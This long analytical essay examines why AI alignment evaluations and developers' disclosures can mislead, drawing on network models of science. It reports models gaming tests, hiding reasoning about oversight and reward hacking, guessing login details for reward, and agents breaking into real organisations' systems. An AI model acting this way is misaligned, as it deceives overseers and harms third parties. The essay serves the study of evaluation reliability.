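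Models can also misbehave when they are aware of oversight or testing. In several of the scenarios that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, the model reasoned extensively about oversight and rewards but still misbehaved at a high rate throughout training. It sometimes realised that it was being evaluated but guessed wrongly what the evaluators wanted. Anthropic examined the internal activity of an early version of Mythos 5.1, mostly in transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning. In some transcripts, the model believed that the setting was fake and gave it a chance to act without authorisation, and it did so. In others, it recognised a test, did not mention it and behaved well. Anthropic did not consider any of these patterns a sign of significant misalignment.

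*The Evaluative Other*, an online essay by Gravity7, reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers found something similar in Gemini. Recognising a scenario as artificial did not reliably improve Gemini's behaviour, because the effect depended on the purpose the model inferred. It acted unethically more often when it treated the scenario as a puzzle or a test of its abilities. Such a test makes the model look worse than it would be in real use, which is the opposite of the bias in the 55 percent example.

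The effect of awareness thus varies with the model and the scenario, and none of the measured rates is an estimate of *a*. A model that mentions tests in 20 percent of transcripts may not have a 20 percent chance of recognising a whole test family and behaving well throughout it. The contrary findings suggest that *a* is small for many current models, at least where the recognition shows in their reasoning. But even if *a* is only .1, a hundred passes favour alignment by 10 to 1 instead of tens of thousands to 1. The results for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 also suggest that an estimate for one model may not hold for the next.

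### When misbehaviour and its signs fall together

Testers who read a model's reasoning can see whether the model mentions a test or plans to cheat, which a record of passes doesn't show. But training can change what a model writes without changing what it does, and then the reasoning is biased in the same way as the test results.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared o3 at the end of the ability training they studied with the version OpenAI released, which had also gone through safety training. The change between the two versions differed greatly across three of their scenarios.

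| Scenario | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Recording values that break a limit, with pressure to falsify them | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
| Answering questions when a high score would block the model's release | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |
| An impossible programming task | 62.1% to 58.3% | Not stated |

The result in the first scenario looks like a success because both misbehaviour and written reasoning about oversight almost disappeared. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give two possible explanations. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. Both explanations predict the same scores, so the likelihood ratio between them stays close to 1 however often someone repeats the test.

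The other two scenarios limit this worry. The released model still misbehaved in the second one, and more often than before. So it had not learned to recognise and pass the whole set of tests, even though they came from the same study. For this model, a varied set of tests could still reveal failures that one excellent result would have hidden.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a model wrote less about reward hacking while its solutions showed more signs of it. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. The run was small, was not part of any released model, and put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to the report, as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent over the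 run, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

Measuring cheating by how often the model discussed it would have suggested a fall of more than half, when cheating had actually become more common. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking in the solutions, the number that the model did not mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline in mentions. A single small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models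 write in their reasoning.

The same difficulty applies to training models to be less aware that they are being tested. Hobbhahn worries that every available method could make this awareness less visible without making it less common. If a developer rewarded models for not mentioning tests, measured awareness would soon be reassuringly low, but the developer would have lost one of the few ways to check that measurement.

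### Failures outside the tested situations

An alignment method can also pass its tests and fail elsewhere because the tests cover the wrong situations, even if the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes models that learned to cheat on programming tasks in training and then began to misbehave in other ways. After ordinary safety training based on chat conversations, the models behaved well in tests that resembled chats but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and acts on its own.

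If every laboratory had tested these models only with chat conversations, they would all have found that the safety training worked, and this would have been true of chats. Repeating the tests, pooling them or checking the testers' honesty could not have revealed the error, but a single well-chosen agentic task could have.

Anthropic's current audit is much broader than this. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions on Mythos 5.1, drawn from about 2,100 scenarios. Another AI model simulated the user and the environment, and a judge model scored the results on several dozen qualities. Many of the sessions gave the model real tools on isolated computers. Still, the sessions provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they came from one largely handwritten list, closely related Claude models ran them, and a single model judged them. Anthropic lists several blind spots, including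 flaws in the simulated computers that could reveal to the model that it is being tested, too few very long tasks, unrealistic interaction between several AI models, and little testing in languages other than English. Anthropic also says that a sufficiently clever model could fool the assessment.

One problem that Anthropic found in training Mythos 5.1 shows how testers can share a blind spot. Some training tasks required the model to operate a computer through its screen but presented a login page without supplying the login details. Models that guessed the details, or got past the page in more drastic ways, earned more reward than those that stopped. When Anthropic built a new test for this behaviour, every Claude model it tested guessed login details in every run. Further checks showed that around half of the computer-use tasks either rewarded such shortcuts or made them possible.

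Anthropic had tested new tasks for these flaws before using them in training, but with older, less capable models that could not find some of the shortcuts. It also had not retested older tasks after improving its checks. The tasks had passed tests run in good faith, and repeating those tests with the same models would have produced more passes. Anthropic discovered the flaws because people read through what the new model was doing during training. It then removed the affected tasks from future training until it could improve them.

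## Alignment failures that are found but not reported

Readers know about the flawed login tasks because Anthropic chose to publish its findings. If a developer finds a failure and keeps it private, outsiders are in much the same position as the policy makers in Weatherall and colleagues' propaganda model.

### Scientists, policy makers and selective sharers in AI

The model's scientists correspond to the people who run alignment evaluations in developers' safety teams, at universities, in government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and at independent evaluators such as the non-profit METR. The policy makers correspond to people who act on the results without running tests, including regulators, business customers and company directors. The selective sharer is whoever decides which results these people see. For tests inside a company, that is usually the company, which publishes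 its results in a system card.

In Weatherall and colleagues' simulations, a policy maker always hears from at least one scientist directly, and the propagandist can add to that evidence but can't block it. When one company builds a model, tests it and publishes the results, the public hears from its scientists only through the company. This arrangement resembles biased production but can be harder to resist. In the earlier example with ten-draw studies, a propagandist had to run at least seven studies a round to outweigh five independent scientists. If a policy maker hears from no independent scientists, even one filtered study a round will eventually mislead her.

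The tobacco companies wanted people to doubt a true claim, whereas an AI developer benefits when people believe that its model is safe. The arithmetic of how filtered evidence shifts beliefs is the same in both cases. But filtering also removes a protection in Zollman's model, where researchers who wrongly favour a new method see it fail. Those failures correct other people's beliefs only if the researchers share them.

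This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, each of which misbehaves in 10 percent of runs, and tests each version 20 times. Any one version has a 12 percent chance of passing all 20 runs, but there is about a 73 percent chance that at least one of the ten will. If one does, the developer sensibly releases it and reports its score accurately. A reader who doesn't know about the other nine versions will take the 20 passes as stronger evidence than they are. If the developer ran 20 fresh tests on the chosen version, there would be an 88 percent chance of at least one failure.

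Ordinary working habits can have the same effect. A team may look harder for mistakes in a test that gave an unwelcome result, and drop that test in good faith when it finds one.

### Private testing on a public leaderboard

The best measurements of this kind of selection come from tests of capability rather than alignment. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to score and rank the models. Singh and colleagues found that it let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they traced 27 private versions to Meta, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten to Google.

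They couldn't see the scores of those private versions, so they ran their own experiment. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four models from other developers fell between them on the leaderboard. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was due to chance, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

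The advantage grows with the number of versions. If the margins are the usual 95 percent intervals, the better of two identical copies scores about 6 points above its true level on average, and the best of 27 identical copies scores about 22 points above it. These figures follow from the margins and do not appear in the paper.

Most of the people who wrote the paper worked for Cohere, a company whose models compete on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this. Their experiment with identical copies is still persuasive, because it depends on chance and not on anyone's judgment of the competitors. But an Arena score measures which answers people like, not whether a model behaves as intended. The study is good evidence that AI companies have tested models privately and disclosed results selectively where the rules allowed it, but not that they treat safety results the same way.

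### What alignment papers report

Measurements of alignment research itself are much more limited. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) checked ten alignment papers for five practices. The papers covered training from human feedback, safety testing, models' internal workings, and robustness.

| Practice | Papers out of ten | 95 percent interval for the whole field |
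|---|---|---|
| Reporting worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17–69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 | 2–40% |
| Citing independent verification of the central claim | 0 | 0–28% |
| Discussing remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 | 60–98% |
| Complete reporting | 1 | 2–40% |

A sample of ten papers gives little information about a field. If a quarter of all alignment papers cited independent verification, a random sample of ten would contain none about 6 percent of the time. Only one of the ten papers had complete reporting, which is consistent with a rate across the field of anywhere from almost zero to two in five. Navaie also coded all ten papers alone, so nobody knows whether another reader would have agreed. A second coder is especially important here because the results support a code of conduct that Navaie proposes in the same paper. Navaie calls the figures indicative and is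 preparing a study of at least 30 papers with two coders.

The zero for independent verification covers only outside checks that authors obtained before publishing. Other teams usually replicate a result after publication, when the original paper can no longer cite them. The nine papers that discuss their limits met a low standard, as Navaie says. Authors can describe what their method might miss without telling readers how many runs they left out.

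Navaie also scored eight influential papers, including OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, against the proposed code. All eight got zero for full reporting, a category that also covers conflicts of interest and procedures for correcting errors. Coders had to give the lower score whenever the evidence was unclear, so a paper could get zero because it didn't mention something, even if nobody had hidden a result. A second coder checked three of the papers and gave the same score 83 percent of the time. Navaie chose the eight papers to test the scoring method, and they are not a representative sample.

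### What system cards omit or change

Companies sometimes release models without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had done this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it had promised the US government in 2023 that all its major public releases would have one. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), only four of which had their own system cards.

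A developer may have tested a model even if it published no system card for it. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 with a system card that covered only a related model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Mahajan and a co-author first described this as the release of a leading model without safety tests. They then added a correction saying that Pro is probably the same model as Thinking, with extra computing power and software around it. They maintain that the complete system should still be tested separately, because the extra computing power makes it more capable at potentially dangerous tasks. Outsiders, including them, can't tell whether OpenAI tested Pro privately.

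Published reports also have large gaps. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examines 186 reports for seven kinds of social impact. For each kind, between 50 and 92 percent of the reports contained no information. These figures cover social impacts, not alignment, and don't show whether a company withheld results or never ran the tests.

A company can also report a failure where few readers will notice it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card for these two Claude models with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to the analysis, the new card included a UK government test in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Mythos 5 had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden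 in its input and at handling risks of self-harm. Simula criticizes Anthropic for reporting these declines quietly, under a reassuring headline.

When it launched the model, Anthropic announced that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. This is consistent with the British result because the two tests measured different things. But someone who read only the announcement would have formed a better impression of the model than someone who read the whole card. Heesen and Bright's go-betweens, who pass on scientific results without much inside knowledge, are more likely to read the announcement.

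Simula found similar declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and considers the pattern common to the industry. It also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination, which occurs when a model trains on material later used to test it, but still disclosed more about it than OpenAI or Google did.

An accurate report may also describe a different model from the one people are using. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that offer their models through an API. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were connected to the model the company had tested. DeepSeek, for example, replaced the model behind the same public name several times. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence. Their finding does not show that any company replaced a safe model with a less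 safe one.

Companies also change their promises about testing. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which they commit to particular tests and to acting on the results. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and checked whether a reader would learn of each important change from the company's own account of the revision. The accounts did not mention 30 percent of these changes. The figure is 64 percent if we include changes they mentioned without making clear what had changed or in which direction. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The accounts omitted or were unclear about 70 percent of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened them.

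These percentages are less certain than they look, because AI models did the initial coding and only Zhu, who designed the rules, reviewed it. A patient reader can usually find silent changes by comparing the two versions. The changes still matter because a safety framework is the closest thing most developers have to a public list of planned tests. If a company drops a test from the list without saying so, readers have no reason to notice that the results never appear.

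### Developers that publish bad news

Developers do publish some findings that reflect badly on them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

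In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which corrected the July account. Anthropic had originally presented the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. It now concluded that the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It admitted that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It reported that in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models still took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Because of the incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

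Anthropic also reported how many records it had searched, which careful readers need to know. The July search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed some with internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, after it began assembling records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

A company that published only favourable results would not have released any of this. But these disclosures are weaker evidence about how many failures stay private. Anthropic had to notify the organisations that its models had attacked, so it could not have counted on keeping the incidents secret. Outsiders were also finding problems independently. Five days after the July disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security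 efforts* (2026). Failures that outsiders could not have discovered are a better test of candour. Examples include Anthropic's flawed login tasks and Google's training run in which the model learned to mention its cheating less often.

Counting published failures is a poor way to compare companies, because a company that looks harder and reports more will appear worse. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its relatively strong transparency. If readers punish companies for reporting failures, other companies have a reason to report less.

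### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives both sides. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details.

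The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was part of the job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

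The dispute does not show that OpenAI suppressed a finding. The story identifies no result that the company kept from the public, and METR had already published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in August. A company can have legitimate reasons to control sensitive information, and outsiders can't judge whether these researchers broke the rules without knowing what they shared. But if other employees became more cautious, less evidence would reach outsiders even if OpenAI never ordered anyone to withhold it. Giving employees clear permission in advance can reduce this risk. For example, Anthropic's agreement with METR allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

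### Registering tests and reporting every run

Registering tests in advance would help careful outsiders notice missing results, as in the twenty-study example. But registration is harder to enforce in AI than in medicine. A clinical trial takes months and involves many people, while a developer can test a model privately in an afternoon, see the result and register the test afterwards. A developer might also train its model on a test's details if they are published in advance, deliberately or by accident.

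Developers can partly solve this by registering a test without revealing it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting AI tests, includes a question about whether developers use methods such as hashes of private preregistrations. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and in practice nobody can write a different document with the same code. A developer could publish the hash before testing and the plan afterwards, which would prove that it had not altered the plan. But it could publish twenty hashes and later reveal only the five plans whose tests turned out well. The method exposes omissions only if the register shows how many hashes the developer filed and the developer must eventually reveal every plan.

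*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes a different register, which would give each safety claim in a system card its own identifier and link it to the evidence. Later investigators could correct a claim without rewriting the report. Such a register would have been useful when Anthropic revised its July explanation, but it would not reveal a test that never led to a claim.

Developers could instead report every run. In the example of ten model versions, readers would see about 20 failures in 200 runs alongside the one perfect score. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private versions, perhaps to three per company at a time. The site could enforce this because it runs the tests and keeps the scores, but nobody outside a developer has a comparable record of its internal tests.

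*Rollout Cards* (2026) describes a standard under which researchers who study AI agents would publish the record of their runs with a list of the data that each analysis used, filtered out or combined. A reader could then discover that a success rate excluded certain runs, but not that the researchers had left runs out of the record altogether. Large records are also hard to check. Anthropic needed automated searches to examine its 481 million records, and one of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the setting as a simulation. Full reporting also can't correct biased tests, and some companies might run fewer tests if they had to publish every result.

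### Duties under state law

Two US states have passed laws requiring some disclosure. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), both require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Developers must report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which could help when employees know about a failure that their company has not reported.

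The incident rules make it riskier to conceal a serious event, but they depend on the developer noticing it and recognising it as serious. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, and a shorter reporting deadline would not have helped. A disappointing result in a routine alignment test may not count as a critical incident. The framework that a company must publish describes the company's plans, but not how many tests it ran or how many versions it tried.

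According to Zhu, SB 53 requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law doesn't define "material modification" or require a list of changes. A company could therefore give general reasons for a revision without mentioning that it had dropped a particular test. Zhu recommends requiring a complete list of changes. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of revisions to its main safety policy. For the one revision that Zhu traced in full, the marked-up copy showed all five important changes, two of which were not clear from Anthropic's other explanations.

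## Whether diversity protects a research community

Disclosure can give outsiders more of the evidence, but it can't correct errors in how researchers gather and interpret it. Many philosophers of science expect diversity to help correct those errors. Researchers can differ in what they believe, which colleagues they hear from, what methods they use and who pays them. The network models treat each kind of diversity separately, and some kinds that help an honest community also make it easier for a company to mislead.

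### Different beliefs and fewer links

Different beliefs help because a community learns about a new option only while somebody is testing it. To find out how communication affects this, Zollman simulated every connected network of three to six researchers, 10,000 times each. Networks with lower density, the share of possible links that exist, reached the truth more often but more slowly. Among networks of six, density predicted success better than any other common measure of a network's shape. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any link would have split the community.

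In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results reaches only a few researchers. After disappointing results for B, about four times as many researchers changed their choice in the complete six-person network as in the most reliable six-person network. When only one researcher was still testing B, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round. The total number of links seems to matter more than how unevenly they are distributed. Zollman found no correlation between that unevenness and success, although Bala and Goyal's "Royal Family" had suggested that the danger lay in a few people whom everybody watches.

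Zollman believed that sparser networks would be more reliable however large the difference between the options. Rosenstock and colleagues tested this by comparing the cycle with the complete network, using success rates for B from .501 to .7 and communities of up to 100 researchers. With ten researchers and 1,000-draw studies, the cycle's advantage was less than two percentage points at a success rate of .51 and zero at .525. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original rate of .501, communities on the cycle found the truth in 100 percent of runs, compared with 99.12 percent on the complete network, but they took an average of 1,977 rounds rather than 20.

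The odds formula shows why such a small change in the success rate matters. When the rate rises from .501 to .525, the share of 1,000-draw studies that favour the worse option falls from about 46 percent to about 5 percent. The factor by which an average study multiplies the odds on B rises from only 1.008 to about 150. Limiting communication stops misleading results from spreading, so it achieves little when they are rare. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that it helps only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, small studies and options that are almost equally good.

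Some alignment questions are hard in this sense. Suppose one training method produces models that misbehave in 1 percent of runs and another produces models that do so in 3 percent. A 20-run test finds no failures 82 percent of the time with the better method and 54 percent of the time with the worse one, so one test is weak evidence of which is better. But developers can often run thousands of tests, which makes the comparison easier without keeping researchers apart.

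Stubbornness can also preserve disagreement. In a 2010 follow-up, Zollman found that communities benefited when researchers started with more extreme beliefs, because a few bad results were then less likely to change everyone's mind. But *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) reports Zollman's finding that when stubborn researchers also have few links to one another, the disagreement lasts indefinitely and the community never settles on the truth.

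### What outsiders learn from a long debate

A slow consensus among scientists can help or harm the policy makers watching them. Weatherall and colleagues compared a cycle, where consensus forms slowly, with a complete network, where it forms quickly, when a propagandist was selectively sharing the scientists' results. Policy makers did better with the cycle when B succeeded 70 percent of the time and studies had 20 draws, but better with the complete network when B succeeded 55 percent of the time and studies had five draws.

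The break-even shares calculated earlier explain the difference. In the easy case, almost any policy maker drifts towards the truth, so a longer debate brings her closer to it. In the hard case, a longer debate makes her more wrong, because even a policy maker who consults every scientist drifts away from the truth.

Hard problems are also the ones where sparse links help scientists. A community that communicates less to protect itself from bad luck may therefore give a propagandist more time to mislead everyone else.

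Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers (2025), in *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake*, consider what the public comes to believe when nobody filters the evidence. In their model, 20 scientists share results only with the colleagues they are linked to, while 20 citizens see every result. All the citizens initially favour A, although B is better. The researchers generated random networks of scientists and measured how clustered each network was, meaning how often a scientist's colleagues were also linked to each other.

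More clustered networks led more scientists to the truth but made it less likely that all the citizens would reach it. In the extreme case, where the scientists had no links at all, fewer than half of them ended up favouring B, because anyone discouraged by a bad result stopped testing B and heard nothing more about it. The citizens still came to favour B because they saw all the results of the scientists who kept testing. A long, fragmented debate can therefore inform the public well if the public sees all of it, but a propagandist can exploit the same debate.

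Ferrari and colleagues describe their results for scientists as consistent with earlier work, but their finding for unbiased scientists is the opposite of Zollman's. This is probably partly because Zollman studied only networks in which results could eventually influence everyone, while a random network with few links can leave some scientists completely cut off.

The pattern changes when people trust those who already agree with them. Ferrari and colleagues used a simplified version of O'Connor and Weatherall's trust formula, again set so that an agent has no trust in anyone whose credence differs from hers by .5 or more. She updates as if a distrusted result had not occurred, which counts slightly against the option it favoured. The results were similar under the original formula, in which distrusted results have no effect.

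At this level of distrust, moderately clustered networks worked best for both groups. In sparse networks, scientists heard too little from people they trusted, while dense networks spread misleading results too quickly. Even so, only a few networks led more than half of the citizens to the truth.

In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of this research, Zollman (2025) concludes that whether more links are good or bad depends on the learning problem, including what people share. In one model, people take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. Suppose you draw two blue marbles and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two red marbles, which already cancels out your evidence for blue, so you reasonably say "red" too. Everyone after you does the same, and the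 group can settle on the wrong colour even if its draws as a whole were not misleading. AI developers could make the same mistake if they saw competitors adopt an alignment method but did not see the test results behind the decision.

### How a funder can exploit different methods

A community with varied methods is vulnerable to industrial selection, in which a company funds researchers whose methods already suit its interests. Holman and Bruner model this process in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017).

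Their historical case is the heart drugs mentioned earlier. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed that suppressing them might save lives, warned that the drugs could also be dangerous, and his group judged treatments by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead measured whether irregular heartbeats became less common, which took days or weeks rather than years. Drug companies funded both men. Morganroth had already been using the same methods, so the companies did not need to corrupt him. They cancelled Winkle's contracts after he found a potential for deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies. Researchers whose methods suited the companies published many papers, wrote textbooks and advised regulators, and their measure gradually became standard even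 among researchers without industry funding. After a trial published in 1989 exposed the danger, one estimate put the number of deaths caused by the drugs in the tens or even hundreds of thousands.

In Holman and Bruner's model, 20 researchers choose between no treatment, which succeeds 50 percent of the time, and a drug that succeeds 45 percent of the time. Each researcher has her own success rate for each option, drawn from a bell curve around the true rate. The differences in these rates represent differences in method. For example, a researcher who counts regular heartbeats will record more successes for the drug than one who counts survivors. Each round, every researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option she thinks is better, and learns from her colleagues' results as well as her own.

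The company funds every researcher whose method makes the drug's success rate look more than three percentage points higher than it is. The money pays for extra trials, 20 per round in one version and 100 in another, but does not affect the researchers' beliefs or methods.

In each round, there is a 2 percent chance that a randomly chosen researcher leaves. A newcomer with random beliefs takes her place and learns the methods of an existing researcher. Researchers who run more trials are proportionally more likely to train the newcomer. Funded researchers therefore produce more of the current evidence and train more of the newcomers, whom the company then funds too.

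In the simulations, as the company spent more, fewer researchers ended up choosing the better option. If all the researchers used the same methods, the company had nobody to select, so its money made no difference. More varied methods made the community less reliable even without the company, because some researchers then had methods that favoured the drug.

The table shows how variety gives the company more researchers to choose from. Its figures follow from the bell curve and do not appear in the paper.

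| Standard deviation of methods | Share of researchers the company would fund | Chance that it can fund at least one of 20 | Share whose methods favour the drug over no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.1% | 3% | Almost none |
| 2 points | 7% | 75% | 4% |
| 3 points | 16% | 97% | 12% |
| 5 points | 27% | Almost 100% | 24% |

The company's money reduces the number of researchers who must use misleading methods for the drug to look effective. Suppose some researchers' methods show the drug succeeding 56 percent of the time, while everyone else's show the true rate of 45 percent. If all 20 researchers run 75 trials each, the pooled results favour the drug over no treatment only if at least ten of them use the misleading methods. If the company pays for 100 extra trials by each researcher who uses those methods, six are enough. Those six also run half of all the trials, so they train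 about half of the newcomers, although they make up less than a third of the community.

### Public funding and lotteries

Adding merit-based public funding to industry funding made the community less accurate in Holman and Bruner's simulations. The public agency in their model funds any researcher who runs more than 75 trials a round. Half of the researchers would qualify without help, but if the company pays for 20 extra trials, about 90 percent of the researchers it supports qualify. The agency therefore gives a disproportionate share of its money to methods that favour the drug. Many of the industry-funded researchers in the heart-drug case also had grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

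The agency did much better when it judged who was productive without counting company-funded trials. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto object that this requires the agency to know which research a company has paid for, and that researchers' disclosures of their financial interests are often seriously flawed.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also doubt that a company could know every researcher's success rate in advance, so they built a model in which the industry funder has to learn whom to support. In the model, 100 scientists test a true hypothesis that the industry wants them to reject. The average scientist's studies support the hypothesis 55 percent of the time, but individual rates vary. The industry funds some scientists, sees their results and becomes more likely to fund those whose results it likes. Half of its choices are random, so that it doesn't commit too early to someone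 who produced a few convenient results by chance. All the scientists keep a tally of the funded results and believe whichever side is ahead.

Over 400 rounds, the industry still disrupted the consensus, which Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto had not expected. When methods varied enough, the industry led the community to the false conclusion. No newcomers enter this model and nobody changes methods, so the industry had these effects only by choosing which scientists could do research.

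When the model also included a funder that chose scientists at random, the industry needed a more varied community than before to push the consensus in the wrong direction. But agreement on the truth took longer than with random funding alone, and some runs never reached it.

A rough calculation shows why this remedy is only partial. Suppose there are 100 scientists, and the industry has learned to fund exactly those whose studies support the truth less than half the time. The random funder supports 50 scientists, whose studies support the truth 55 percent of the time on average, and every grant produces one result. If the scientists' rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the industry funds about 31 scientists with an average of 44 percent, and the combined results favour the truth by 51 to 49. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the industry funds about 40 scientists with an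 average of 36 percent, and the combined results favour the falsehood by 54 to 46.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto recommend exploring random funding but want more modelling before anyone adopts it. They did not test a merit-based funder in their model, so they cannot say how much better a lottery would do under the same conditions. In most real proposals, reviewers also reject weak applications before the lottery. If they judged quality by past output, this step could restore the advantage of company-funded researchers.

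### Longino's argument for diversity

These results seem to conflict with the philosopher Helen Longino's influential 1990 argument that a scientific community is more likely to be objective if it includes more points of view. People who share an assumption may not notice it, while someone with a different background can question it. The argument also requires that researchers respond to criticism and that intellectual authority is shared fairly equally.

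The models of industrial selection leave out this kind of criticism. The simulated researchers add up results without asking how their colleagues define success, whereas a real cardiologist can object that a regular heartbeat is not the same as survival. The models are therefore a poor test of whether diversity helps people find hidden assumptions, but they do show that having different methods in a community is not enough to protect it.

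The heart-drug case also suggests how money can weaken criticism. Researchers with other views attended the drug companies' conference on how to evaluate the drugs, but the organisers gave the platform to speakers who favoured the companies' approach. The field had the variety of views that Longino recommends, but those views were not treated equally. Funding made some methods more prominent before anyone had shown that they were better.

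Uniformity protects the community in Holman and Bruner's model partly because they define it so that when methods don't vary, every researcher measures the true success rate. Real communities can be uniformly wrong. If every cardiologist had measured only heartbeats, the companies would not have needed to select anybody, and the 1989 trial that counted deaths might never have taken place.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto argue that commercial interests can co-opt diversity, though they do not reject it. A community needs different methods to discover a shared error, but it also needs some protection against funders who expand only the methods that suit their interests.

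### Who employs alignment researchers

AI developers employ many of the people who study alignment. Anthropic published the experiments on training away blackmail, OpenAI published the study of metagaming, and Google ran the experiment in which a model learned to mention reward hacking less often. Other researchers work for government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute or non-profits such as METR. These examples show that developers produce much of the important evidence, but they don't show what share of the field's funding developers provide.

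Developers also control access to their models. The metagaming study used versions of o3 from different stages of its training, and Anthropic's researchers suppressed features inside Claude. Outsiders can do similar experiments on open-weight models, but they can't repeat these two without the developer's help. Researchers with different funders may therefore still depend on the same few companies.

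Industrial selection could also happen in alignment research. Short tests in constructed scenarios are quick and cheap, like counting irregular heartbeats. Checking how a model behaves over months of real work takes much longer. If developers gave more staff and computing power to teams that produced quick, encouraging results, those teams would publish more and train more newcomers. Their methods could then become standard even if every researcher was honest.

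Employment by developers is not evidence of industrial selection. Developers have supported work that produced unwelcome results, such as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's discovery of the flawed login tasks. To detect industrial selection, someone would have to compare the methods that gained funding and access with those that lost them, and check whether the methods that gained them tended to give more favourable results.

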